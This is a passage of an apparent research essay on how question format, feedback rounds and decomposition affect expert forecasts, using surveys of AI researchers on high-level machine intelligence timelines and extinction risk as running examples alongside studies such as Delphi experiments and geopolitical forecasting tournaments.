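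The experiment with dots is an exception because the experimenters knew that the number lay between 150 and 250 and set the ranges to match, which gave the students a useful hint. Whoever chooses the dates for a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't know what range the answer lies in. If the dates influence respondents, they add to the bias that everyone shares.

The 2023 survey produced two dates for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2040 and 2057, depending on the question format. These experiments do not show which date is better. They do give an organiser who wants to find the best forecasters a reason to ask for dates at fixed probabilities, provided someone checks that respondents have understood the question.

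The format also determines what analysts can average. Suppose one expert expects HLMI between 2034 and 2036, and another between 2054 and 2056. Averaging their probabilities gives each period a 50% chance and the years between them none, while averaging their dates gives 2044 to 2046, a range neither expert predicted. Averaging the dates may still produce the better forecast. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares the two methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and finds that averaging the values did better. But unlike inflation forecasts, HLMI forecasts can include "never", and a few such answers are enough to make an average of dates useless.

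### Why wording moves the number

One cause is partition dependence, a drift towards an even split over whatever options the question presents. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple version of this is

reported probability = (1 − w) · p + w · (1/n),

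where p is what the person would say without the bias, n is the number of options, and w is the strength of the pull.

A question's wording can change how many options people consider, even when it doesn't list them. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated experiments from 2003, this time with 603 Americans. Half of them estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two options, yes and no. The other half estimated the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answers were 24% and 15%, although the questions mean the same thing. The effect also appeared when participants had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a job candidate a median chance of 70% under the two-option wording and 50% under a wording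 that brought all ten candidates to mind.

Most effects were smaller than in the original experiments, and wording made no reliable difference to the probabilities people gave on a question about share prices. Wording also didn't affect how many people chose a gamble on a similar event over a safer payment. This is only weak evidence that choices are steadier than stated probabilities, because the stated probabilities for share prices hadn't reliably changed either.

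AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome 9% on average when it was one of five options, but gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% when asked about it directly. Partition dependence might help explain the difference, since an even split would be 20% for the first question and 50% for the second. If the bias explained the whole difference, the formula would give w = 0.24 and p of about 5.5%. This is only an illustration, because the two questions describe somewhat different outcomes.

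The same bias can't explain why researchers gave later dates for HLMI when the survey fixed the years. The survey used 10, 20 and 40 years, which divide the future into four periods. Spreading probability evenly over those periods gives 50% within 20 years, as does splitting it evenly between yes and no. The median answer for 20 years was 30%. A pull towards 50% would have raised that answer and brought the two formats closer together, so the gap might have been even larger without it. The experiments show that format can change answers a lot, but none of them predicts the direction of this gap.

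Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject. But leading experts in decision analysis, whose profession involves eliciting probabilities, still showed it.

Support theory, a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, describes a different cause: naming the parts of an event raises the total. In this model, people judge a description of an event, not the event itself, by how much evidence comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

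s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "human extinction this century" brings to mind 1 unit of support and "survival" brings to mind 19. The judged probability of extinction is then 1/20, or 5%. If the question instead lists extinction from AI, an engineered pandemic, nuclear war, or anything else, the four items might bring to mind 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 units. The total is now 2, so the judged probability rises to 2/21, or about 10%, without any new information. A similar process could explain why the survey's median was higher for extinction through loss of control over AI than for extinction from AI by any route.

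The two causes are hard to separate in practice, because a longer list both adds reminders and changes the even split. An old experiment gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start. When the list left out several faults, people moved too little of their probability to "all other problems". The usual explanation was that they had forgotten the missing faults. Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting can't be the full explanation, because partition dependence also appears with ranges of a number, and hardly anyone needs reminding that an exchange rate could be between 80 and 85.

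The third cause is anchoring on the response scale, where people take the numbers offered as a hint about what answer is reasonable. Eyting and Schmidt tested this in a separate experiment by changing the position and width of the preset ranges. Both changes greatly affected the average and spread of the distributions people reported.

Changing the scale can also matter when the question offers no ranges. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered 40 two-choice general-knowledge questions and judged how likely they were to be right. Some gave a probability, while others said how many they would get right out of 100 questions on which they felt equally certain. The second group tended to give lower numbers, and fewer of them claimed complete certainty.

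Time pressure probably makes people more dependent on such cues, and researchers answering a mass survey are presumably in a hurry. Windschitl and Krizan (*Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, 2005) asked people to estimate their chances in imaginary raffles. Someone with three of ten tickets has a 30% chance whether one rival holds the other seven or seven rivals hold one each, but the second raffle feels easier to win to someone who compares their tickets with each rival's in turn. People relied more on these comparisons when they had to hurry and when they answered in words rather than numbers.

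### Five percent or one in 15 million

The most extreme result of this kind comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's specialists gave similar medians of 6% and 3%.

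In a follow-up survey, the institute gave members of the same sample ten examples of probabilities, many of them very low. The examples included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. The graduates then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

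Both the scale and the examples had changed, and the survey can't show how much each contributed. The scale may have mattered because people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the numbers run from perhaps 5 to 95, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. It is also awkward to write 1 in 15 million as a percentage, since it comes to 0.0000067%. The examples may have mattered because the new median was remarkably close to the example about the presidency, as if people had looked for something comparably unlikely and adjusted a little. An experiment with four groups would separate the two effects by testing percentages and "1 in X", each with and without the examples.

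The ratio between the two risks changed little with the format. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and half of it when they used the new format. Medians are a crude guide here, but the graduates seem to have had some idea of how the risks compared and almost no idea of how large they were.

It is unclear how much the question format affects the percentages that experts give, because the institute tried the second format only on the public. Experts are plausibly less affected, since many of them had a view before anyone asked and superforecasters are used to converting odds into percentages. This would fit Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge weakens partition dependence. But even a much smaller effect could change how people read the experts' estimates. If the specialists' 3% for extinction from AI fell by three orders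 of magnitude instead of six, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

AI Impacts, whose own survey asks for percentages, addresses the problem in its methods FAQ. It argues that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would put 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that all of them meant a minuscule probability.

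The graduates' answers don't look like rounding, since their median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. They may never have had a tiny number in mind, and may have built an answer from whatever the question supplied.

AI Impacts also points out that, to its knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that even if it is real, the lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable. Both points are fair, since a list of lightning strikes and future presidents is no more neutral than a scale from 0 to 100. AI Impacts adds that if the low numbers were what people believed on reflection, those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines should give lower numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This argument is less convincing, because people who think the risk is high have more reason to spend time thinking about it.

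The finding that most AI researchers see a real risk may well hold in another format. AI Impacts could easily test this by asking a random part of its next sample to answer in the form "1 in X".

Researchers have done little work on eliciting very small probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since started a project on better ways to do it. Comparisons seem a promising place to start, given how steady the graduates' ratio was. Researchers could ask respondents whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a given rare event, then repeat the question with a more or less likely event, depending on the answer.

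### What a protocol can do about format

The most direct remedy is to ask each person in both formats. Suppose a researcher is asked when the chance of HLMI will reach 50% and says in 20 years, but later, when asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, says 30%. A facilitator can show the researcher both answers and ask which one to keep, and why.

The two questions shouldn't be asked back to back. Someone who has just written "20 years" may copy it across, which would make the answers agree without improving either. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied experts who answer online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. In their model, a reported probability is a weighted mix of the expert's real opinion, an even split across the options and the answers to earlier questions. The model can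 also be used to estimate these biases and subtract them afterwards.

Software can catch cruder errors while the respondent can still fix them. One line of code could detect the descending values that Zhu and colleagues found, or a probability that falls as the date gets later. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) cites evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and presents a questionnaire that measures how well people follow the rules of probability. That supports using coherence to choose forecasters. But pushing someone to be coherent may not improve their forecast, since they can fix a contradiction by changing the better of two answers.

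The IDEA protocol's four-step interval question uses no preset numbers, since experts supply both the range and the best guess. They also choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator rescales every interval to a common level. Suppose an expert says 8 to 60 years, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, and the common level is 90%. Each arm of the interval grows by a factor of 90/60, the lower from 12 years to 18 and the upper from 40 to 60, which gives an interval of 2 to 80 years. This method assumes that uncertainty grows linearly, an assumption with little justification beyond convenience.

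It is doubtful that the procedure improves the best guess. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments with 550 people, some of whom gave their best guess before building the interval and some after. The order made little difference to accuracy. Asking for a range doesn't remove partition dependence either. In two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability rather than a single probability, and their answers were still biased towards an even split.

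Drawing a distribution may work better than typing numbers. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled what information each person saw, so every question had a correct answer. People who built the whole distribution on a graphical display were more accurate than people who answered separate questions about its average or extremes. A similar display could show AI researchers the whole curve that their three answers imply, including the part after the last date, and let them change it before an analyst fits one for them.

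## Experiments on feedback rounds, discussion and stated reasons

A better question format can help someone who answers alone. Delphi and the IDEA protocol also show people what others answered and let them revise their own answers. This nearly always makes the answers more similar. It is harder to tell whether it makes them more accurate, partly because many experiments score individuals rather than the group's combined answer.

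### Delphi against the unaided average

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review is the best-known tally of experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than the unaided average in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than groups that talked freely in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.

If Delphi made no difference and each untied study were a coin toss, it would beat the unaided average in 12 or more of 14 studies about 0.6% of the time, and beat a committee in five or more of six about 11% of the time. So the evidence that Delphi beats the unaided average is fairly strong, but the evidence that it beats a committee is weak. A tally also counts small and large improvements equally. Dalkey's experiment with 20 factual questions, in which the median improved on eight and got worse on four, would count as a win.

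Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods. They also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, such as the panel's expertise and the feedback it gets. They suspect that a Delphi run to the ideal specification would do better, which may be true, but few people have checked. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published in the same journal as their review, notes that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out relevant details.

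### Who moves, and in which direction

In 1987, Parenté and Anderson-Parenté proposed what is now the usual explanation of why Delphi should work. In their account, when people see the group's answer, those who know less take it as a sign that their estimates are off and revise them, while those who know more keep theirs.

Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They answer 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and only the person who answered 100 knows the subject well. That person is confident and doesn't change the answer, so the group's result depends on how the other four revise theirs.

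| | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 60 |
| The other four move halfway to the median | 40, 50, 60, 70, 100 | 60 | 64 |
| The other four move halfway to the confident member | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 80 | 80 |

If the four move towards the median, the mean improves slightly, but the median can't change, because the person in the middle stays put and nobody else crosses to the other side. An organiser who reports the median therefore gains nothing from this kind of convergence. The median improves only if some people move past it towards the person who knows better, and to do that they need some way of recognising who that is.

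If the true value is 50 instead, the organiser sees the same numbers, but the confident member is wrong and the same movements do harm. When the others move towards the median, the mean's error grows from 10 to 14. When they move towards the confident member, the mean and the median both end up 30 away from the true value.

If the true value is 50, convergence on the median also cuts the average individual error from 26 to 18, even though the group's mean becomes less accurate. An experimenter who scored only individuals would conclude that feedback had worked.

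In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) asked students 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building and the percentage of Americans with a pet. Ninety-two students answered every question twice, alone. The rest worked in groups of eight to ten. They saw each other's first estimates and confidence ratings, chatted online for 90 seconds and then gave a second private estimate. Some earned money for their own accuracy and others for the accuracy of the group's median, but the choice of incentive made no consistent difference.

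People answered 12 of the 16 questions significantly more accurately after discussing them in groups, while answering twice alone didn't help on any question. When estimating the top speed of the world's fastest train, the median individual error fell from 86 to 64 mph in the groups but rose from 75 to 86 mph among students working alone.

Gürçay and colleagues conclude that the groups' combined estimates improved too, but their main tests compare the errors of individuals. They also offer a model of what happened, in which a person's second estimate is

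(c/n) · first estimate + (1 − c/n) · group's first median,

where n is the size of the group and c is the number of other members the person expects to beat. The estimates that this model predicts were more accurate than people's first estimates on 94% of the questions. But nobody in the model ever moves past the median, so a group with an odd number of members ends with exactly the median it started with. (In an even-sized group the median can shift a little.) Much of the individual improvement could therefore have happened without any improvement in the group's answer.

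The experiment partly supports the mechanism. On 12 of the 16 questions, the most accurate member of a group changed their answer less than the others did, and on all 16 the least accurate member changed theirs more. Some of this is because people whose answers are far from the rest have more room to move. On two questions, the percentage of Americans with a pet and the percentage whose income was too low to owe income tax, the most accurate members seem to have changed more than the others. The typical answers to these questions were more than 20 percentage points off, and discussion did not reliably improve them. One would expect this if most of a group shared a wrong impression and the person closest to the truth gave way.

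### Agreement for its own sake

In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) raise the possibility that Delphi "simply" induces consensus. They modelled what made people change their minds when forecasting Australian rules football.

Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, explain why anonymity might not be enough to prevent this. Anonymity stops a senior or talkative member from dominating, but panellists still see where most of the others stand. Some will move towards the majority because they don't like being the odd one out, and others because they assume so many people must know something. If panellists can see how confident the others are, they may also defer to confidence that reflects status rather than knowledge. Delphi would then have less of an advantage over cheaper ways of combining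 judgments. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory test of a Delphi variant in which social influence was still substantial, even though people saw only a summary of the group's answers.

We have good reason to distrust confidence as a guide to accuracy. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of marine forecasts by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), neither participants' ratings of their own expertise nor their years of experience had any important correlation with accuracy. Participants also named colleagues they considered experts, 85 of them men and 37 women. Among the participants themselves, men's 80% intervals contained the true value about 61% of the time, and women's about 81% of the time. The nominations didn't favour the better-calibrated group, although the imbalance may just reflect who works in the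 field.

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) tested people's resistance to a majority. The 252 participants answered ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events, giving a reason and a confidence rating for each answer. They then saw six to 18 answers with reasons, collected earlier from other people. Two thirds of these answers were always the opposite of the participant's own, which the participant could then change.

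Experiments that use stored answers need far fewer participants. Comparing 60 real groups of five with 60 real groups of nine would take 840 people. With stored answers, 120 are enough, plus a few dozen to supply the answers.

Neither the number of answers nor the variety of reasons affected how much people's accuracy changed. Contrary to the experimenters' prediction, people who had been more confident at first were not significantly less likely to switch. This is a problem for the theory that better-informed people hold firm, because it is hard to see what besides confidence would make them do so. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness did switch more often. The test was harsh, though, because every participant faced a majority that disagreed with them, whether or not the participant was right. The head count therefore contained no information about the truth, unlike in real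 groups, where the majority is often right.

The consensus objection can't fully explain these results. If the groups had only converged on their first median, they would have tied with the unaided average, but they beat it in 12 of 16 studies. In at least some of those studies, people's estimates must have moved towards the truth and not just towards each other.

### Discussion among reef experts

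The IDEA protocol is meant to help people recognise who knows better by having them talk. Hemming and colleagues tested it on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C and how many coral trout commercial fishers would catch. They could score only 13, because the agency that counts stranded turtles changed its methods partway through.

Of the 305 people invited, 76 gave a first set of estimates. The organisers divided them at random into eight groups, sent each group a graph of its members' anonymous estimates, and passed comments around by email for ten days. Then 58 people gave a final answer or confirmed their first one. Most of the others dropped out because they were too busy.

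To score a best estimate, the organisers rescaled it and the true value so that the lowest answer anyone gave to that question was 0 and the highest was 1. With b as the rescaled estimate and x as the rescaled truth, the error is

|log₁₀((x + 1)/(b + 1))|,

which is zero for a perfect answer and at most about 0.30. They also converted everyone's ranges to 80% intervals.

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
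|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group (5 to 9 people) | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Error when all 58 people's answers are averaged | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Median group's intervals containing the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Intervals containing the truth, all 58 averaged | 69% | 69% |

Discussion seems to have helped, but averaging helped more. Before discussion, a typical individual's error was 0.042 and a typical group's was 0.031. Discussion reduced the group's error to 0.027. It made less difference to the average of all 58 people's estimates, which had an error of 0.030 at first and 0.029 after ten days of discussion, and the intervals contained the truth no more often. The result might have been different if all 58 had talked in one forum instead of eight.

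The groups' improvement in interval coverage is also very small. With 13 questions, going from 69% to 77% means that the intervals contained ten true values instead of nine. The typical width stayed the same, so the groups at least didn't achieve this by giving wider ranges.

The median participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. Individuals improved their estimates in a median of 67% of their changes, but the groups' averages moved closer to the truth on only 52% of the questions where they moved. The averages still became more accurate overall because changes toward the truth tended to be larger than changes away from it.

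Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no control group that answered twice without discussion. The students who worked alone in the experiment by Gürçay and colleagues got no better the second time, but they answered on the spot and couldn't look anything up. The reef participants had weeks to read more, so some of their improvement might have come without discussion.

The discussion most clearly succeeded in catching misunderstandings. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral predator, a survey would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. One participant first answered 60, then wrote during the discussion "fortunately I was wrong to write 60", mentioned that coral cover there was around 40%, and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. A one-shot survey would have kept the 60, and one such answer can badly distort a mean. Two other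 questions were ambiguous even though the agencies collecting the data had checked the wording, and the facilitator clarified them between rounds.

### Working alone, seeing the crowd, or working in teams

The largest experiment on interaction was part of the forecasting tournaments that produced the superforecasters. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report its first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, with 199 questions about events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to work alone, alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. Team members could share news, reasons and criticism on a website. In each of these conditions, some volunteers also got forecasting training.

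Forecasters who saw the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than those who worked alone, and forecasters in teams were more accurate still. The published test statistics imply that seeing the crowd's forecasts improved accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations and working in a team improved it by a further 0.34. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the average team member did better than about 63% of the people who only saw the crowd's forecasts. In the second year, which dropped the crowd-only group, teams beat lone forecasters by about half a standard deviation. Mellers and colleagues write in their 2019 chapter on geopolitical risk that the teams' advantage appeared four years in a row.

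The average Brier scores of volunteers without forecasting training show when the advantage appeared. They use the two-outcome version, in which lower is better.

| First year, no forecasting training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

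In the first week, team members did no better than people who only saw the crowd's numbers. By the last week, their scores were 29% lower than those of people working alone. This suggests that teams were good at finding and sharing news as a question neared its end. The second year's results fit this explanation less well, since untrained teams already led in the first week by 0.38 to 0.46, but their lead was again proportionally larger at the end.

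Teams also had an advantage besides exchanging information, because the organisers taught them how to work as a team, explain forecasts and criticise constructively. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of discussion and instruction.

As in the student experiment, the scores measure individuals. A weak forecaster can improve a lot by copying a better teammate, while the team's average forecast may hardly change. The volunteers who saw the crowd's forecasts are a useful check, because they could copy too and teams still beat them. But a fair test of teams would compare each team's pooled forecasts with the pooled forecasts of people who worked alone. The 2019 chapter comes closest. It reports that the project's best combined forecast beat a simple average from a control condition by as much as 60%. But that forecast also gave more weight to people with good records and pushed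 probabilities towards 0% or 100%, so the figure doesn't show how much the teams contributed.

Teams did worse on at least one question with a surprising outcome. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams with forecasting training scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One question is weak evidence, and a low probability may have been sensible, but the result shows that a shared, well-argued view can lead to a worse score when an unlikely event happens.

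### Numbers alone, or numbers with reasons

In the five-person example, the median improved only when people moved past it, towards the member who knew better. Panellists who see only numbers have no grounds for doing that. If someone answers 100 while the median is 60, the other panellists can't tell whether that person has seen a new data set or misread the question. Knowing the person's reasons could help them tell, and Bolger and Wright argue for including reasons in the feedback.

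The direct evidence for this is old and fairly sparse. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Best, in which a Delphi group that received statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics. They also cite a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which either kind of feedback was better than none. An influential study by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that groups who saw only numbers were no more accurate than the combined answers of people working alone. Gürçay and colleagues first suspected that this was because the groups saw no reasons. But when they reanalysed the data using their own error measure and tests, numbers alone did seem to help, so at least part of the disagreement was about how to measure accuracy.

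Meijering and Tobi (2016) ran an experiment inside a real Delphi study, giving some experts both reasons and summary statistics and others only reasons. They measured how many experts dropped out, how much opinions changed and how much agreement grew, but not accuracy.

Panellists might not read everyone's reasons, but Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021) found no sign of information overload or boredom in groups of up to 19 people. Sharing reasons is therefore feasible in groups of that size, though a panel as large as the ESPAI sample would have to split into many small groups or read summaries.

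What people wrote to each other also offers hints about which kinds of discussion help. Gürçay and colleagues had three raters code the students' 90-second chats. Groups whose members stated more estimates, or changed them more, did somewhat better. Groups that asked more questions did worse, perhaps because their members were aware that they knew little. Sharing information that others might lack made no reliable difference. All the categories together explained only about 3% of the variation in group error, and 90 seconds is too short for much argument. In the geopolitical tournament, team members who wrote more comments were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2. Diligent people probably comment more and forecast better, so this doesn't show that the comments helped.

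Most of these experiments can't show whether writing down a reason improves the writer's own forecast. In the 2023 experiment on opposing majorities, for example, everyone had to give a reason, so there was no comparison group. The most relevant result comes from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), which Mellers and colleagues cite in their 2014 paper for the idea of making people consider contradictory evidence. Participants became less overconfident when they had to write a reason why their answer might be wrong, but writing a supporting reason didn't help. The questions tested general knowledge rather than forecasting, but the result suggests that a survey should ask respondents why their answer might be wrong instead of asking them to "explain your answer", because most people will respond to that with arguments for what they have just said.

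### When feedback helped, and whether AI questions qualify

Feedback helped most where people had misread the question. Misreadings may also explain part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, and a facilitator could check this in an afternoon by asking people what they had pictured. Correcting misreadings should make answers more stable, and also more accurate if many people had misread the question in the same way.

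Feedback also helped when some group members knew more than others and could show it. An engineer who knows how fast the fastest train goes can convince a group in 90 seconds. Researchers mostly can't do this for long-range questions about AI. Some know more than others about how current systems work, but none has seen a technology replace all human labour, and none could produce a fact that would settle the date. They would have to judge each other by confidence or reputation, which are poor guides. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the two camps disagreed about as much after months of written argument as before.

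Fresh evidence also seems to have made teams useful, at least in the first year of the geopolitical tournament, when their lead grew as each question neared its end. In a question's first week, teams did no better than people who had seen only the crowd's numbers. News about AI arrives constantly, but forecasters disagree about what it implies for 2047, so a question about that year is in effect still in its first week.

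Feedback does the most harm when most of the group shares a mistaken impression, as with the students who guessed how many Americans own a pet, because discussion then moves the dissenters towards the majority's mistake. AI researchers read the same papers and work with the same systems, so they may well share mistaken impressions about AI, and nobody can identify these in advance. An organiser can at least keep the first, private estimates and publish them next to the final ones, so that readers can see who changed their estimate and in which direction.

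Questions about AI that resolve within about a year are more like the questions in these experiments. Some panellists will know relevant facts about a benchmark or product that others don't, and new evidence arrives during the discussion. Once the answer is known, the organiser can compare the accuracy of the pooled first and final forecasts.

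## Breaking a forecast into parts and conditions

If nobody in a group knows enough to answer a question, the organiser can replace it with several smaller questions that people know more about, then combine the answers by arithmetic. Forecasters call this decomposition.

One form breaks a quantity into parts and multiplies or adds them. For example, a country's yearly sales of trousers are the number of people who wear them times the number of pairs each person buys. The other form uses conditions. The forecaster names an event, makes one forecast assuming that it happens and another assuming that it doesn't, and weights the two by the event's probability:

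P(U) = P(c) · P(U | c) + P(not c) · P(U | not c).

Here U is the outcome being forecast, c is the event, and P(U | c) is the probability of U if c happens. If c has a 30% chance of happening, and U has a 50% chance if c happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, then P(U) is (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.22, or 22%. The method also works for quantities and for more than two events. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how the number of events affects the precision of the result. Adding events makes each question more specific, but it also requires people to make more judgments, each of which could be wrong.

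AI Impacts asks about single occupations before it asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), but these questions don't count as decomposition in this sense, because no rule combines the answers.

### When splitting a quantity helped

The main experiments concern estimates made by multiplying parts together. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse if the estimate is too low. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that is too high or too low by a factor of 10 scores 10.

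They first reanalysed two earlier studies. Six problems from a 1988 study, such as estimating how much mail US post offices handle, had very large answers on which people disagreed widely. Direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. On three similar problems from a 1975 study, decomposition cut the typical error from a factor of 18 to 5.7. But on five problems from the 1988 study with smaller answers and more agreement, it raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

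They then ran a new experiment with 280 people, randomly assigning them to estimate each quantity directly or in parts.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
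| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting an estimate into parts reduced the error on five of the six large quantities, but only three of those improvements were statistically significant. It increased the error on three of the four small quantities.

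MacGregor and Armstrong get their roughly 20-fold gain on the large quantities by subtracting one error ratio from the other. For wheat, the error ratio fell from 45.7 to 6.9, which they count as a gain of 39, although the error shrank only about sevenfold. Dividing the ratios instead gives a typical gain of about fourfold, which is still large.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can go wrong. People's estimates of each part varied as widely as their direct estimates of the answer, so splitting replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. One part was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two. Errors in the parts also multiply. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), but if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors nearly cancel (1.2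 × 0.8 = 0.96).

Decomposition seems to have helped mainly by preventing very large errors rather than by producing close answers. Only 9% of the decomposed estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 11% of the direct ones. Both groups were badly overconfident, expecting 33% and 39% of their answers to be that close.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend decomposition only when people are very unsure of the answer, the answer is likely to be very large, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They suggest checking this with about 20 people first.

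Some questions about AI meet these conditions, such as how many calculations it will take to train the largest model of 2030. The probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 probably doesn't, because an ordinary percentage can't be wrong by a factor of a million. Estimates of a very small probability of extinction can be that far off, and MacGregor and Armstrong expected tiny numbers to confuse people as much as huge ones do. But they didn't test any tiny numbers, and the answers to all their questions came from almanacs and fact books, so the experiment tested estimation rather than forecasting.

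### Five steps at 80%

Multiplying probabilities creates further problems. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely it is that driverless lorries will carry most of a country's road freight by 2040. The forecaster lists five requirements: the software can drive safely in any weather, it costs less than a driver, regulators approve it, insurers cover it, and haulage firms replace their fleets. The forecaster thinks each is 80% likely, so the chance of all five is

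0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

Small errors in the step probabilities change the result a lot if they all go the same way. With five steps, 90% per step gives 59%, and 70% per step gives 17%.

The calculation also assumes that each 80% is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Someone who considers each step on its own is answering a different question. For example, suppose there is a 75% chance that driverless freight turns out to be fairly easy, in which case each step is 95% likely. Otherwise it is hard, and each step is only 35% likely. Each step considered alone still has an 80% chance (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the chance of all five is now

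0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 58%.

The true figure is much higher than 33% because success at one step is evidence that the whole project is easy. Once the first step succeeds, the chance of the second rises from 80% to 88%. Once the first four have succeeded, the chance of the fifth is 95%. If we don't know how the steps depend on each other, five separate probabilities of 80% are compatible with any overall chance from 0% to 80%.

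The product also covers only one route to the outcome. The government might build roads on which lorries don't face bad weather or other traffic. If such alternatives have a 20% chance of working when the original chain fails, the total probability is 33% + 67% × 20% ≈ 46%.

Both mistakes make the outcome look too unlikely in this example. Listing several alternative causes of an event tends to make it look more likely, as support theory predicts. An organiser can therefore unintentionally lower the forecast by asking about necessary steps, or raise it by asking about separate routes.

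One safeguard is to break the question up in two ways and compare the results. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1991 experiment by MacGregor and Lichtenstein in which people estimated a quantity by two different methods and then reconciled the estimates. Most settled on a value between the two. Such a compromise is sensible if both estimates are reasonable, but not if one of them leaves out a major route to the outcome.

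### Finding the events that would change people's minds

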